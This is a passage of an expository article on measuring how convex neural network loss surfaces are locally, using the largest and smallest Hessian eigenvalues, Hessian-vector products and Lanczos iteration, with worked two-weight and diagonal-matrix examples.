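# Mapping the local convexity of neural network loss surfaces with extreme Hessian eigenvalues

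## What Hessian eigenvalues say about convexity

The Hessian of a function is the matrix of its second derivatives, and its largest and smallest eigenvalues are the function's maximum and minimum curvature at a point. Researchers use these two numbers to judge how close a neural network's training loss is to being convex, or bowl-shaped, around a given setting of the network's weights. Convexity matters for training because any local minimum of a convex function is also a global one. Neural network losses are not convex as a whole, yet simple gradient methods drive them very low. One possible reason is that the loss is nearly convex in the regions where training takes place, which researchers can test using the eigenvalues.

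A network with d weights turns an input x into an output f(θ, x), where θ is the list of all d weights. The training loss is the average error over m training examples,

L(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(f(θ, xᵢ), yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the right answer for example xᵢ and ℓ is a penalty such as the squared error. With the data fixed, L depends on the weights alone. Its graph is the loss surface, a landscape over a space of d dimensions.

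### Curvature along a direction

The gradient g of the loss is the list of its d first derivatives. The Hessian H is a d × d matrix whose (i, j) entry is the second derivative ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. H is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter.

The Hessian H determines how the loss curves at θ in each direction. Along a direction v, a vector of length one, the loss is a function of one variable, φ(t) = L(θ + tv). By the chain rule, its slope at θ is φ′(0) = gᵀv and its second derivative is φ″(0) = vᵀHv. The loss therefore bends upward along v if vᵀHv is positive and downward if it is negative.

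An eigenvector of H is a direction u that H only stretches, Hu = λu, and the stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue. For a unit eigenvector uᵀHu = λ, so each eigenvalue is itself the curvature along a particular direction. A symmetric matrix has d mutually perpendicular unit eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d, and any direction v is a mixture c₁u₁ + … + c_d u_d whose squared coefficients add up to one. Multiplying out gives

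vᵀHv = c₁²λ₁ + c₂²λ₂ + … + c_d²λ_d.

The curvature along any direction v is therefore a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it lies between the smallest, λmin, and the largest, λmax. It reaches each limit when v is the corresponding eigenvector.

### From curvature to convexity

A function is convex on a region if the line segment between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. The region must itself contain the line segment between any two of its points. The textbook appendix *Convex Functions* states that a twice-differentiable function is convex on such a region exactly when its Hessian H is positive semidefinite at every point there. Positive semidefinite means that vᵀHv ≥ 0 for all v, which is the same as λmin ≥ 0.

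The argument again uses a one-dimensional walk. If λmin ≥ 0 everywhere in the region, the second derivative of the loss is never negative along any segment in it, so the slope never decreases and the chord stays on or above the curve. If λmin < 0 at some point inside the region, the loss bends downward along a short walk in the direction of the corresponding eigenvector, and a chord across that walk lies below the curve.

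Convexity on a region requires λmin ≥ 0 everywhere in it, so a single point with λmin < 0 rules out convexity on any region around that point, but a single point with λmin ≥ 0 does not establish it. Grosse, in *Taylor Approximations*, a chapter of course notes from 2021, mentions the function −w⁴, whose second derivative is zero at w = 0 even though that point is a maximum. If λmin is strictly positive at a point and the second derivatives are continuous, the eigenvalues also vary continuously, so the loss is convex on some ball around the point, though the size of the ball is unknown. Large networks seldom have a strictly positive λmin. Grosse notes that their Hessians tend to have many zero eigenvalues, because some changes to the weights do not affect the loss.

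### A network with two weights

For example, a network might multiply its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If its only training example has input 1 and correct answer 1, the output is ab and the squared-error loss is L = ½(ab − 1)². The Hessian of L has rows (b², 2ab − 1) and (2ab − 1, a²).

| Weights (a, b) | Loss | λmax | λmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
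| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.281 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| (1.1, 1.1) | 0.022 | 2.63 | −0.21 |

At (0, 0) the gradient is zero, but the loss rises in one direction and falls in another, so the origin is a saddle point. It is the only saddle point on this surface, as *The Landscape of Multi-Layer Linear Neural Network* (2021) reports for the same function without the factor ½. The global minima are the points on the curve ab = 1.

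The point (1, 1) is one of those minima. It passes the test, with a zero eigenvalue in the direction along the curve. At (1.1, 1.1), where the loss is still close to zero, λmin is negative. The determinant of H is (1 − ab)(3ab − 1), so H is positive semidefinite exactly when ab lies between ⅓ and 1. Every global minimum is at the upper edge of that band, where ab = 1, and λmin is negative as soon as ab exceeds 1. The loss can also be shown to be nonconvex without eigenvalues, since (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5) both have zero loss but their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), has a loss of about 0.16.

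### Where negative curvature comes from

The loss is a composition. The network maps weights to outputs, usually in a complicated way, and the penalty ℓ maps outputs to a number, usually in a simple and convex way. Differentiating the composition twice splits the Hessian into two parts, H = G + R. For one training example,

G = JᵀSJ and R = Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂fₖ) ∇²fₖ,

and for the whole training set one averages over examples. J holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, S holds the second derivatives of the penalty with respect to the outputs, and ∇²fₖ is the Hessian of the network's k-th output.

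G, the Gauss-Newton matrix, contains only first derivatives of the network. It is the Hessian we would get if we replaced the network with its linear approximation at θ. If the penalty is convex in the outputs, as squared error and the usual cross-entropy loss for classifiers are, then vᵀGv = (Jv)ᵀS(Jv) ≥ 0 for every v, so G has no negative eigenvalues. Any negative curvature must then come from R, which multiplies the network's second derivatives by the output errors. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) calls R the Nonlinear Modeling Error matrix. G cannot represent negative curvature caused by the errors, as *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) points out, so a convexity check has to use the full H.

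The two-weight network shows the parts at work. There J = (b, a), S = 1 and the error is ab − 1. At (0.5, 0.5) the error is −0.75, and

- G has rows (0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25);
- R has rows (0, −0.75) and (−0.75, 0).

Along the diagonal where both weights grow together, G contributes a curvature of 0.5 and R contributes −0.75, for a total of −0.25. Along the other diagonal, where one weight grows as the other shrinks, G contributes nothing, because the output does not change to first order, and R contributes +0.75. So at this point, R accounts for all of λmax as well as the negative eigenvalue. R generally has eigenvalues of both signs, so G and R are not simply the positive and negative parts of the Hessian.

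For squared error, R vanishes when the network fits every training example exactly, because every error is then zero. Grosse stresses that reaching a minimum of the loss is not enough. A network too small to fit its data has some nonzero errors even at its global minimum, and R remains nonzero there. With cross-entropy, the errors shrink as the network assigns higher probability to the right answers, but they never reach zero.

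It is tempting to conclude that a network which fits its data well must sit in a convex region. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, show why this fails. When a network has more weights than its data impose equations, the exact solutions form a continuous surface, and that surface is generally curved, like ab = 1. The minimizers of a convex function always form a convex set, which a curved surface is not. So the loss is generally not convex in any neighborhood of an exact solution, however small. Their proof uses the split: at the solution R is zero and G has many zero eigenvalues, and a tiny step away switches R back on in directions where G has nothing to set against it. (The formal proposition needs the second-derivative matrix of some output to have high rank. The two-weight network is too small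 to qualify, but its determinant settles the matter directly.)

Adding a ridge penalty, which raises the curvature in every direction by the same constant κ, doesn't help much either. Rhee and Byun (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Accuracy and Indefinite Hessians*, study squared error with such a penalty. Under assumptions about smoothness and about how sharply the sets of equal output bend, they prove that G with the penalty included matches the full Hessian's curvature to within about 30 percent in all directions at every global minimizer. They also prove that the same low-loss set contains a point where G and the penalty together give a curvature of κ along some direction, but the true curvature is −⅞κ or lower. The negative curvature this guarantees is only about as large as κ, which can be tiny compared with λmax. The theorem therefore shows that the curvature can be negative, but its size,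 which matters for how convex the surface is in practice, still has to be measured.

Many networks also lack the smoothness that the convexity test assumes. The ReLU activation outputs max(0, x), which has a kink at zero and a second derivative of zero everywhere else. Grosse calls second derivatives of ReLU "nonsensical", though software will return zero for them. As Dauphin and colleagues work out, the diagonal of R is therefore zero in practice for a plain ReLU network. The eigenvalues of a matrix with a zero diagonal sum to zero, so R must have a negative eigenvalue unless it is the zero matrix. Kinks can also make a function non-convex without producing a negative second derivative. For example, −|w| has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at its peak, where the second derivative doesn't exist. So for a ReLU network, a negative λmin still refutes convexity, but the absence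 of one at every smooth point would not strictly prove it.

An experiment by Dauphin and colleagues shows that this part of R has practical effects. They trained image classifiers with ReLU and with GELU, a similar activation without the kink, and both reached 76.8 percent accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark. They then added a penalty on the size of the gradient, which brings the Hessian into every training step. Moderate penalties improved the GELU networks and harmed the ReLU ones. The penalty became more useful for ReLU when the researchers gave it an artificial second derivative, and less useful for GELU when they set its second derivative to zero.

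Much work on optimization drops R anyway. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, deliberately drop it for a language model with 150 million weights, because a quadratic model built from G is convex and cannot decrease to minus infinity. They also measured the language model's full Hessian and found negative eigenvalues.

### Convex-looking plots and a matrix too large to store

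In the two-weight network, plotting the loss against a with b held at 0.5 gives an upward parabola, and so does plotting it against b with a held at 0.5. At (0.5, 0.5), the curvature along each axis is 0.25, the average of the eigenvalues 0.75 and −0.25. Neither plot shows that the loss curves downward in a direction between the two axes.

*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) plots the loss of image classifiers of realistic size on two-dimensional slices through trained solutions. Deep networks without skip connections (links that carry a signal past some of the layers) produced jagged, chaotic plots. Networks with skip connections, and shallow ones without, produced smooth basins with convex contours. The paper suggests that good architectures train easily because "large, flat, nearly convex attractors" dominate their landscapes, so a random starting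 point probably already lies inside one. That explanation would lose its support if the convexity were an artifact of looking at only two of a great many dimensions. Under the heading "Are we really seeing convexity?", the paper asks whether the plots missed significant "hidden" non-convexity.

The Hessian's eigenvalues can reveal non-convexity that a two-dimensional plot misses, because λmin is the lowest curvature over all directions. Li and colleagues therefore compute λmin and λmax at each point of their slices and compare their magnitudes. For a neural network, it is infeasible to write out the full Hessian H and pass it to a standard eigenvalue routine.

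Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, give figures for a modest network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers that classifies handwritten digits. It has about 3.3 million weights, so its Hessian has about 11 trillion entries, which would take 44 terabytes at four bytes each. Symmetry makes half of them redundant, which agrees with their figure of approximately 20 terabytes. They call computing all the eigenvalues "absolutely out of reach". The number of operations grows with the cube of the matrix's width, reaching some 10¹⁹ here, and mapping convexity would require repeating the computation at every grid point. Storage grows with the square of the number of weights, so half the matrix would take about 56 petabytes for the language model of Meterez and colleagues, which has 168 million weights including its embedding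 layers and is small by the standards of 2026.

Checking convexity requires only the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian H. Alain and colleagues computed these for their network without storing H, using a routine that needs only the product of H with one vector at a time.

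## Multiplying by the Hessian without storing it

Software can compute the product of the Hessian H with a vector v without forming the d × d matrix. The product Hv has only d entries, one for each weight, and gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v. Its dot product with v is the curvature vᵀHv. Lanczos iteration estimates λmax and λmin from a series of Hessian-vector products.

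### Differentiating the gradient once more

The exact method uses the identity

Hv = ∇(∇L · v),

where v is a fixed list of numbers. The gradient g = ∇L depends on the weights θ, so g · v = Σᵢ gᵢvᵢ is an ordinary function of the weights with a single number as its value. Its derivative with respect to θⱼ is Σᵢ (∂gᵢ/∂θⱼ)vᵢ = Σᵢ Hⱼᵢvᵢ, which is the j-th entry of Hv.

Software such as PyTorch and JAX computes gradients by automatic differentiation. The program breaks the loss into elementary steps and evaluates them in order (the forward pass), then applies the chain rule from the last step back to the first (the backward pass). One backward pass yields all d entries of the gradient because the loss is a single number. The dot product g · v is also a single number, so a second backward pass, through the steps that produced the gradient, yields all d entries of Hv.

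For the two-weight network with L = ½(ab − 1)², at (0.5, 0.5) and with v = (1, 0), the calculation runs as follows:

1. The forward pass gives the error e = ab − 1 = −0.75.
2. The first backward pass gives g = (eb, ea) = (−0.375, −0.375).
3. The dot product with v picks out g · v = eb.
4. The second backward pass differentiates eb. The weight a affects it only through e, which gives b · b = 0.25. The weight b affects it through e, which gives a · b = 0.25, and also directly, which gives e = −0.75. The total for b is −0.5.

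So Hv = (0.25, −0.5). This is the first column of the Hessian, as it should be for v = (1, 0).

Forward-over-reverse differentiation replaces the second backward pass. While calculating the gradient, the program also tracks each quantity's rate of change as the weights move along v. In the example, a has rate 1 and b has rate 0, so e has rate b = 0.5. The gradient entry eb then has rate 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the entry ea has rate 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.5. The result is the same as with a second backward pass, and the program gets the gradient with no extra computation.

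Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (*Neural Computation*, 1994), derived the Hessian-vector product Hv using an operator R that takes the derivative of any quantity f(θ + rv) with respect to r at r = 0, so R{θ} = v and R{∇L} = Hv. R obeys the sum, product and chain rules, so applying it to each line of a program that computes a gradient produces a program that computes Hv. Pearlmutter credited Paul Werbos with deriving the identity Hv = ∇(∇L · v) in 1988, and noted that Martin Møller had independently discovered the same algorithm as his own. Researchers now often call the double backward pass the "Pearlmutter trick", as in *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026), although that method is closer to Werbos's derivation.

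The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) describes a third way to order the operations. Forward differentiation along v gives the number g · v without computing the full gradient, and a single backward pass then gives Hv.

### Time, memory and the sum over the data

Pearlmutter showed that a Hessian-vector product takes time and memory proportional to the number of weights, about as much as a gradient. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Efficient O(N) Hessian Vector Product with Pearlmutter trick* gives a more detailed count. If a forward pass takes C operations, a gradient takes about 2C. The double backward method takes about 4C, because its second backward pass goes through the steps of both earlier passes. Mixing forward and backward differentiation takes about 3C.

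ICLR Blogposts, a machine-learning conference's site, published timings of Hessian-vector products for an image classifier (ResNet34), an image transformer and the language model BERT. In compiled JAX code, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient, and the double backward method was slightly slower than the others. PyTorch's timings were less consistent. Products took four to five times as long as a gradient for the two transformers, and forward-over-reverse was unexpectedly slower than double backward.

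In theory, double backward needs more memory because it stores the intermediate values of both the forward pass and the first backward pass. In the benchmark, this held for uncompiled JAX code, but compilation removed the difference. Overall, computing a Hessian-vector product took two to three times as much memory as computing a gradient.

Attention layers in transformers usually run on fused kernels, which are single GPU programs that save memory and come with their own backward pass. These kernels generally don't support a second backward pass, so *Momentum Streams* had to switch to a plainer implementation. *FlashBoB* (2026) introduces an attention routine that does support it, and users can substitute it without changing the rest of the model.

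The training loss is an average over m examples, so its Hessian is the average of the examples' Hessians, and

Hv = (1/m) Σᵢ Hᵢv.

A program can therefore hold θ and v fixed, compute the product for one batch of examples at a time, and average the results weighted by batch size. Memory use depends on batch size, while time grows in proportion to m. Using only some of the data saves time but introduces sampling error, which is most troublesome for λmin. Some code sums the examples' losses instead of averaging them, which multiplies every eigenvalue by m but leaves the ratio |λmin/λmax| unchanged. The PyTorch library curvlinops, which uses forward-over-reverse products, supports both conventions.

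### Finite differences and their two errors

A program that can compute only gradients can still approximate the product by comparing the gradients at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε.

Here v has length one and ε is a small step. The approximation has two errors, which respond to ε in opposite ways.

The truncation error comes from the curvature changing between the two points. Let g″ and g‴ be the second and third derivatives of the gradient along v. A Taylor expansion gives

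∇L(θ ± εv) = g ± εHv + (ε²/2)g″ ± (ε³/6)g‴ + …

Subtracting the two versions cancels g and g″. Dividing by 2ε leaves Hv + (ε²/6)g‴, so the truncation error grows as ε².

The rounding error comes from the computer's limited precision. If the computer stores numbers with a relative error u, each gradient has an error of about u‖g‖. The two gradients are almost equal, so their difference is small but still has an error of about that size. Dividing by 2ε magnifies this error in proportion to 1/ε.

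The total error is roughly (ε²/6)‖g‴‖ + u‖g‖/ε. Setting its derivative with respect to ε to zero gives the best step,

ε* = (3u‖g‖ / ‖g‴‖)^(1/3),

and at this step the error is proportional to u^(2/3). Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, give the same rule without the constant and turn it into operating ranges for two number formats. In float32, where u is about 10⁻⁷, the best step is between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² and the product's error is near 10⁻⁵. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large language models, u is about 4 × 10⁻³, the best step is about 0.1 and the error is near 10⁻².

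A 1 percent error matters more for λmin than for λmax, because an error in a symmetric matrix can shift any eigenvalue by as much as the size of the error, however small the eigenvalue is. According to *Numerical stability*, a guide for users of a Hessian software library, Lanczos estimates are likely to be off by three to five times the error of a single product. With bfloat16 products, an eigenvalue ratio of 0.03 could therefore be entirely rounding error. The guide recommends exact products in float32 or float64 for precise eigenvalues of small models.

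Granziol and Juarev tried a range of steps ε when estimating the Hessian's spectrum for Pythia-160M, a language model with about 160 million weights. The useful steps were smaller than their rule suggests. Isolated large eigenvalues appeared clearly only for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. The predicted range assumes that ‖g‖ and ‖g‴‖ are about equal, which can explain the failure at 10⁻². If ‖g‴‖ is a thousand times larger than ‖g‖, the best step is ten times smaller than predicted.

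The failure at 10⁻⁵ may occur because adding a tiny εv to a much larger θ rounds away part of v, a problem that Pearlmutter described and the error formula omits. A unit vector spread evenly over 160 million weights has entries of about 8 × 10⁻⁵, so a step of 10⁻⁵ changes each weight by about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Float32 numbers near 0.02 are 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a weight of that size wouldn't change. Bfloat16 numbers near 0.02 are 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ apart, so even a step of 0.1, which adds only about 8 × 10⁻⁶, would leave the weight unchanged. The 10⁻² error for bfloat16 includes gradient rounding but not this loss.

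The problem gets worse as models grow, because the entries of a unit vector shrink as 1/√d. Granziol and Juarev used ε = 10⁻⁴ for a model with about 120 billion weights. That step would change a typical weight by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is also too little to alter a float32 weight near 0.02. Their Hessian-vector products for that model may therefore only loosely reflect the intended direction.

### Weights spread over many GPUs

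Finite differences are nevertheless attractive for large models, whose weights don't fit on one GPU. A common solution is fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), in which each GPU stores only a slice, or shard, of the weights. During a pass, the GPUs exchange shards one layer at a time. They then sum their gradients, and each GPU keeps only the part for its own shard.

Granziol (2025) explains in *HessFormer* that FSDP breaks the double backward method because it combines the gradients outside the record of steps that the second backward pass needs to follow. His software keeps that record intact by placing whole layers on different GPUs, and it computes exact products for a model with 70 billion weights. However, the GPUs mostly wait for one another, since each layer needs the output of the one before.

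Granziol and Juarev need only ordinary gradients, which FSDP already provides. Their method works as follows:

1. Each GPU adds its own slice of εv to its shard of the weights.
2. The GPUs run a normal gradient pass over the data and keep the result.
3. Each GPU subtracts its slice of 2εv, which moves the weights to θ − εv.
4. The GPUs run a second gradient pass over the same data and subtract its result from the first.
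5. Each GPU restores its weights and divides its share of the difference by 2ε.

Every GPU ends up with its own slice of Hv, and no GPU ever has to hold the whole vector. The cost is two gradient passes plus some simple arithmetic. Granziol and Juarev timed the method on two Qwen language models, using sequences of 1,024 tokens:

| Weights | GPUs | Batch size | Seconds per product |
|---|---|---|---|
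| 0.6 billion | 1 | 160 | 12.40 |
| 0.6 billion | 2 | 160 | 7.93 |
| 0.6 billion | 4 | 160 | 4.06 |
| 0.6 billion | 8 | 160 | 2.16 |
| 32 billion | 8 | 64 | 9.36 |
| 32 billion | 16 | 72 | 5.20 |

Eight GPUs were 5.7 times as fast as one. In a separate comparison on a 32-billion-weight model with eight GPUs, the new method took 22 seconds with a batch of 80 sequences, while HessFormer took 90 seconds with a batch of 32. The Lanczos steps around each product added less than 2 percent to the time. Granziol and Juarev call their products "exact" because they use the full Hessian rather than a simplified version, but the products still contain the truncation and rounding errors.

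### Choosing which loss to differentiate

A program differentiates the loss it evaluates, and several settings change that loss without changing the weights. Two researchers can therefore measure different Hessians for the same trained network.

Batch normalization is one such setting. It rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and variance. In evaluation mode, these statistics are fixed averages accumulated during training. In training mode, they come from the current batch, so an example's loss depends on the other examples in it. Itin (2026) points out in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* that the function being differentiated is then the expected loss of a random batch, not the loss of the training set treated as one batch. The Hessian's definition therefore depends on the batch size.

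Training mode also makes some negative curvature almost unavoidable. Suppose w holds the weights of a filter whose output goes straight into batch normalization. Multiplying w by a positive number does not change the normalized output, so the loss is flat along w and wᵀHw = 0. The same invariance implies that Hw = −g_w, where g_w is the gradient with respect to those weights. A positive semidefinite matrix with wᵀHw = 0 must also have Hw = 0, so λmin is negative wherever g_w is not zero. Implementations add a small constant to the variance, which makes the invariance approximate. In evaluation mode the statistics are fixed, so rescaling w changes the output and the argument no longer applies.

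The choice between training and evaluation mode can greatly affect the measured eigenvalues. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, compared two wide residual networks trained on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, one with a penalty on large weights and one without. In training mode, the penalized network's largest eigenvalue in magnitude was almost 30 times that of the unpenalized network. In evaluation mode, it was nearly 1,000 times as large. Granziol prefers evaluation mode for studying how well a network generalizes, because the network makes predictions in that mode. Training mode is more relevant to whether training takes place on a nearly convex surface, because the optimizer works on the loss computed in that mode.

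Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, raises a similar choice. If the program draws new random units for every product, each product uses a different Hessian. The error is worse with finite differences, because the two gradients then differ by an amount that doesn't shrink with ε, and dividing by 2ε magnifies it. Researchers can avoid this by reusing the same random draw or by switching to evaluation mode, as the HessFormer code does. Granziol and Juarev kept a model in training mode while fine-tuning it, so that the products would use the Hessian of the loss the optimizer was reducing.

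Weight decay can take the form of a ridge penalty, which raises every eigenvalue by the same amount. This barely affects a large λmax, but it can turn a slightly negative λmin positive. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) measures λmax for the loss without the penalty, even though the networks were trained with weight decay.

Researchers can also restrict the product to some of the weights, such as those in one layer, by setting the other entries of v to zero and ignoring the same entries of Hv. The restricted Hessian's smallest eigenvalue is a minimum over fewer directions, so it cannot be lower than the full Hessian's λmin. A restricted measurement can therefore miss negative curvature, as the plot of the two-weight network's loss against a single weight did.

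Analyzing layers separately and combining the results doesn't solve this, because the curvature that links different layers can be large. Granziol and Juarev tested this on the Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights. They compared each layer's share of the full product Hv with the product of that layer's own block of H and the matching part of v. The difference averaged 94 percent of the full product's size.

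### Bends that automatic differentiation misses

For networks with ReLU activations, exact Hessian-vector products and finite differences can disagree even without rounding error, because automatic differentiation computes the curvature of the current smooth piece and ignores the kinks where pieces meet.

A simple example has one weight w and a loss that averages 1,000 functions max(0, w − c), with the kinks c spaced evenly from 0.001 to 1. Between 0 and 1, this loss is very close to the parabola w²/2, whose curvature is 1. Automatic differentiation gives a second derivative of 0 everywhere, because the loss is made of straight pieces. At w = 0.5005, a finite difference of the slope with ε = 0.01 spans 20 kinks, each of which raises the slope by 0.001, and gives 0.02/0.02 = 1. With ε = 0.0001, it spans no kinks and gives 0, as automatic differentiation does.

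On a smooth surface, the finite difference equals the average of H(θ + tv)v for t between −ε and ε. On a ReLU surface, it also includes the jumps in the gradient at any kinks between θ − εv and θ + εv. Different directions v cross different kinks, so the products no longer come from the single matrix that Lanczos iteration assumes.

Itin separates the two kinds of curvature by defining two Hessians for a ReLU network. The regular Hessian is the average of the Hessians that automatic differentiation returns for each batch. The population Hessian is the second derivative of the loss after averaging over all possible inputs, which smooths out the kinks. For a finite training set, the regular Hessian is the correct second derivative at almost every point, but it doesn't predict how the loss changes over a step that crosses many kinks.

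The curvature that the regular Hessian misses can be negative. Itin calculated it for a single ReLU unit learning to imitate another, with random Gaussian inputs. When the two units' output weights have the same sign, the missing curvature is negative or zero in every direction. In networks with up to four units, it had both signs, with eigenvalues from −0.95 to +0.07. Automatic differentiation can therefore make a ReLU surface look more convex than it is over a realistic step. Itin also measured training steps of convolutional networks on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. In the ReLU networks, kinks caused most of the gap between the actual change in loss and the change predicted from the gradient and the regular Hessian.

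Rowan (2025), in *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning*, found that omitting the contribution of ReLU's kinks can also spoil training. He trained a ReLU network with 50 hidden units to solve a simple differential equation. The loss contained the slope of the network's output, so its gradient already involved the second derivative of ReLU, and PyTorch left out the kinks' contribution. Training stalled at a poor solution, and when Rowan started the network at the correct one, training with the faulty gradients moved it away. With gradients computed by finite differences of the loss, the same network reached a lower loss and a more accurate solution.

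## How Lanczos iteration with implicit restarts finds the extreme eigenvalues

Lanczos iteration uses the result of each Hessian-vector product to choose the direction for the next. Cornelius Lanczos published the method in 1950. It improves on power iteration, which needs the same kind of product but makes much less use of the results.

### Power iteration

Power iteration starts from a random unit vector v, replaces it with Hv scaled back to length one, and repeats. If the starting v is c₁u₁ + … + c_d u_d, where the uᵢ are eigenvectors of H with eigenvalues λᵢ, each multiplication by H multiplies the uᵢ component by λᵢ. After j rounds the components are in proportion to cᵢλᵢʲ, so the eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest magnitude comes to dominate. The curvature vᵀHv then approximates that eigenvalue, including its sign.

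For example, let H be the diagonal matrix diag(10, 1, 0, −1). Its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries and its eigenvectors are the coordinate axes. The curvature along the start vector v = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 is 2.5, the average of the eigenvalues. After one round, the vector is proportional to (10, 1, 0, −1) and the curvature is 9.80. After two rounds, it is proportional to (100, 1, 0, 1) and the curvature is 9.998.

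Sorensen (1996), in *Implicitly Restarted Arnoldi/Lanczos Methods for Large Scale Eigenvalue Calculations*, names two drawbacks of power iteration. The first is that it finds only one eigenvalue. In the example it finds 10, and the component along the eigenvector for −1 shrinks toward zero. At a point where the negative eigenvalue had the larger magnitude, it would find λmin and miss λmax.

Power iteration can also converge very slowly or not at all. The unwanted components shrink by a factor of |λ₂/λ₁| per round, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the eigenvalues with the largest and second-largest magnitudes. At the saddle point of the two-weight network, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so this factor is 1 and the unwanted component never shrinks. Starting from (1, 0), power iteration alternates between (0, −1) and (1, 0), and the curvature along both vectors is 0.

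Slow convergence is also hard to notice. Programs often stop when two successive estimates nearly agree, but the estimates can still be far from the true eigenvalue. If λ₂ is 99 percent of λ₁, for example, the remaining error is about 50 times the latest change.

After finding one eigenvector, a program can look for further eigenvalues by subtracting the part of H that belongs to that eigenvector and starting again. This is called deflation. *Krylov methods for the Hessian*, a tutorial notebook, warns that errors in the earlier eigenvectors spoil the results after about five rounds.

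Power iteration also discards useful information, because it replaces each vector with the next and never combines them. In the example, the first product is Hv = (10, 1, 0, −1)/2. Subtracting 10v leaves (0, −9, −10, −11)/2, which has no component along the dominant eigenvector. The curvature along this new vector is −0.13, so combining v and Hv is already enough to show that H has a negative eigenvalue.

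### The Lanczos recurrence

Lanczos iteration considers every combination of the vectors that power iteration produces. After m steps (m no longer counts training examples), these combinations form the Krylov subspace

K_m = span{v, Hv, H²v, …, H^(m−1)v}.

The largest and smallest Ritz values are the highest and lowest curvature along any direction in this subspace. The subspace is only part of the full space, so the largest Ritz value cannot exceed λmax and the smallest cannot be lower than λmin. Stopping Lanczos iteration early therefore underestimates λmax and overestimates λmin. Rounding errors aside, a single negative Ritz value proves that λmin is negative.

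The vectors v, Hv, H²v and so on make a poor basis for calculation because they become nearly parallel as the dominant eigenvector takes over. Lanczos iteration instead builds perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, v_m that span the same subspace. It starts with v₁ = v and β₀ = 0, and step j works as follows:

1. Compute the product w = Hv_j.
2. Compute the curvature along v_j, which is α_j = v_jᵀw.
3. Remove the parts of w that lie along the last two basis vectors: r = w − α_j v_j − β_(j−1) v_(j−1).
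4. Set β_j to the length of r, and v_(j+1) to r/β_j.

Rearranging the last two steps gives the three-term recurrence

Hv_j = β_(j−1) v_(j−1) + α_j v_j + β_j v_(j+1).

Because H is symmetric, we only need to subtract the components of w along two basis vectors, v_j and v_(j−1). For any vᵢ with i < j − 1, the product Hvᵢ is a combination of v₁, …, v_(i+1), all of which are perpendicular to v_j. By symmetry vᵢᵀHv_j = (Hvᵢ)ᵀv_j = 0, so w has no component along vᵢ to remove.

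The numbers α and β form a small m × m matrix T, with α₁, …, α_m on the diagonal, β₁, …, β_(m−1) just above and below it, and zeros elsewhere. If V is the matrix with columns v₁, …, v_m, then T = VᵀHV, so T describes how H acts within the subspace. The Ritz values are the eigenvalues of T, which a standard routine can compute because T is small even after hundreds of steps.

In the example with H = diag(10, 1, 0, −1), the calculation goes like this:

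1. The first product gives α₁ = 2.5. Subtracting 2.5v₁ from Hv₁ leaves r = (3.75, −0.75, −1.25, −1.75), which has length β₁ = 4.387.
2. Dividing by that length gives v₂ = (0.855, −0.171, −0.285, −0.399).
3. The second product gives α₂ = 7.175.

T now has 2.5 and 7.175 on its diagonal and 4.387 in both off-diagonal entries. Its eigenvalues, the Ritz values, are 9.81 and −0.13. The estimate of λmax is within 2 percent of the true value, but the estimate of λmin is about an eighth of the true value.

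### Knowing when to stop

The same quantities show how accurate a Ritz value is. Suppose τ is a Ritz value and y is the corresponding unit eigenvector of T. The matching direction in the full space is the Ritz vector x = Vy. Applying the recurrence to every column of V shows that Hx − τx is a multiple of the next basis vector v_(m+1), and that its length is

‖Hx − τx‖ = |β_m y_m|,

where y_m is the last entry of y. This length would be zero if x were an exact eigenvector. A program can therefore measure the error in the eigenvector equation from two numbers it already has, without forming x or computing another product. Sorensen calls |β_m y_m| the Ritz estimate.

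For a symmetric matrix, at least one true eigenvalue lies within the Ritz estimate of the Ritz value τ. If every other eigenvalue is at least δ from τ, the error in τ is also at most the square of the Ritz estimate divided by δ, which is often a sharper bound. For the upper Ritz value in the example, the estimate is 1.36 and δ is 8.81, so the error is at most 0.21. The actual error is 0.19.

A small Ritz estimate shows that a Ritz value is close to some eigenvalue, but not necessarily to the most extreme one. The lower Ritz value has a smaller estimate than the upper one. Its estimate of 0.81 guarantees an eigenvalue between −0.95 and 0.68, but the only eigenvalue in that range is 0, not λmin = −1.

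### Why the two ends converge first

Every vector in the m-dimensional Krylov subspace has the form p(H)v, where p is a polynomial of degree m − 1 or less. If v has component cᵢ along the eigenvector uᵢ, then p(H)v has component cᵢp(λᵢ), so the curvature in its direction is a weighted average of the eigenvalues λᵢ with weights cᵢ²p(λᵢ)². The largest and smallest Ritz values are the highest and lowest averages that any such polynomial can give.

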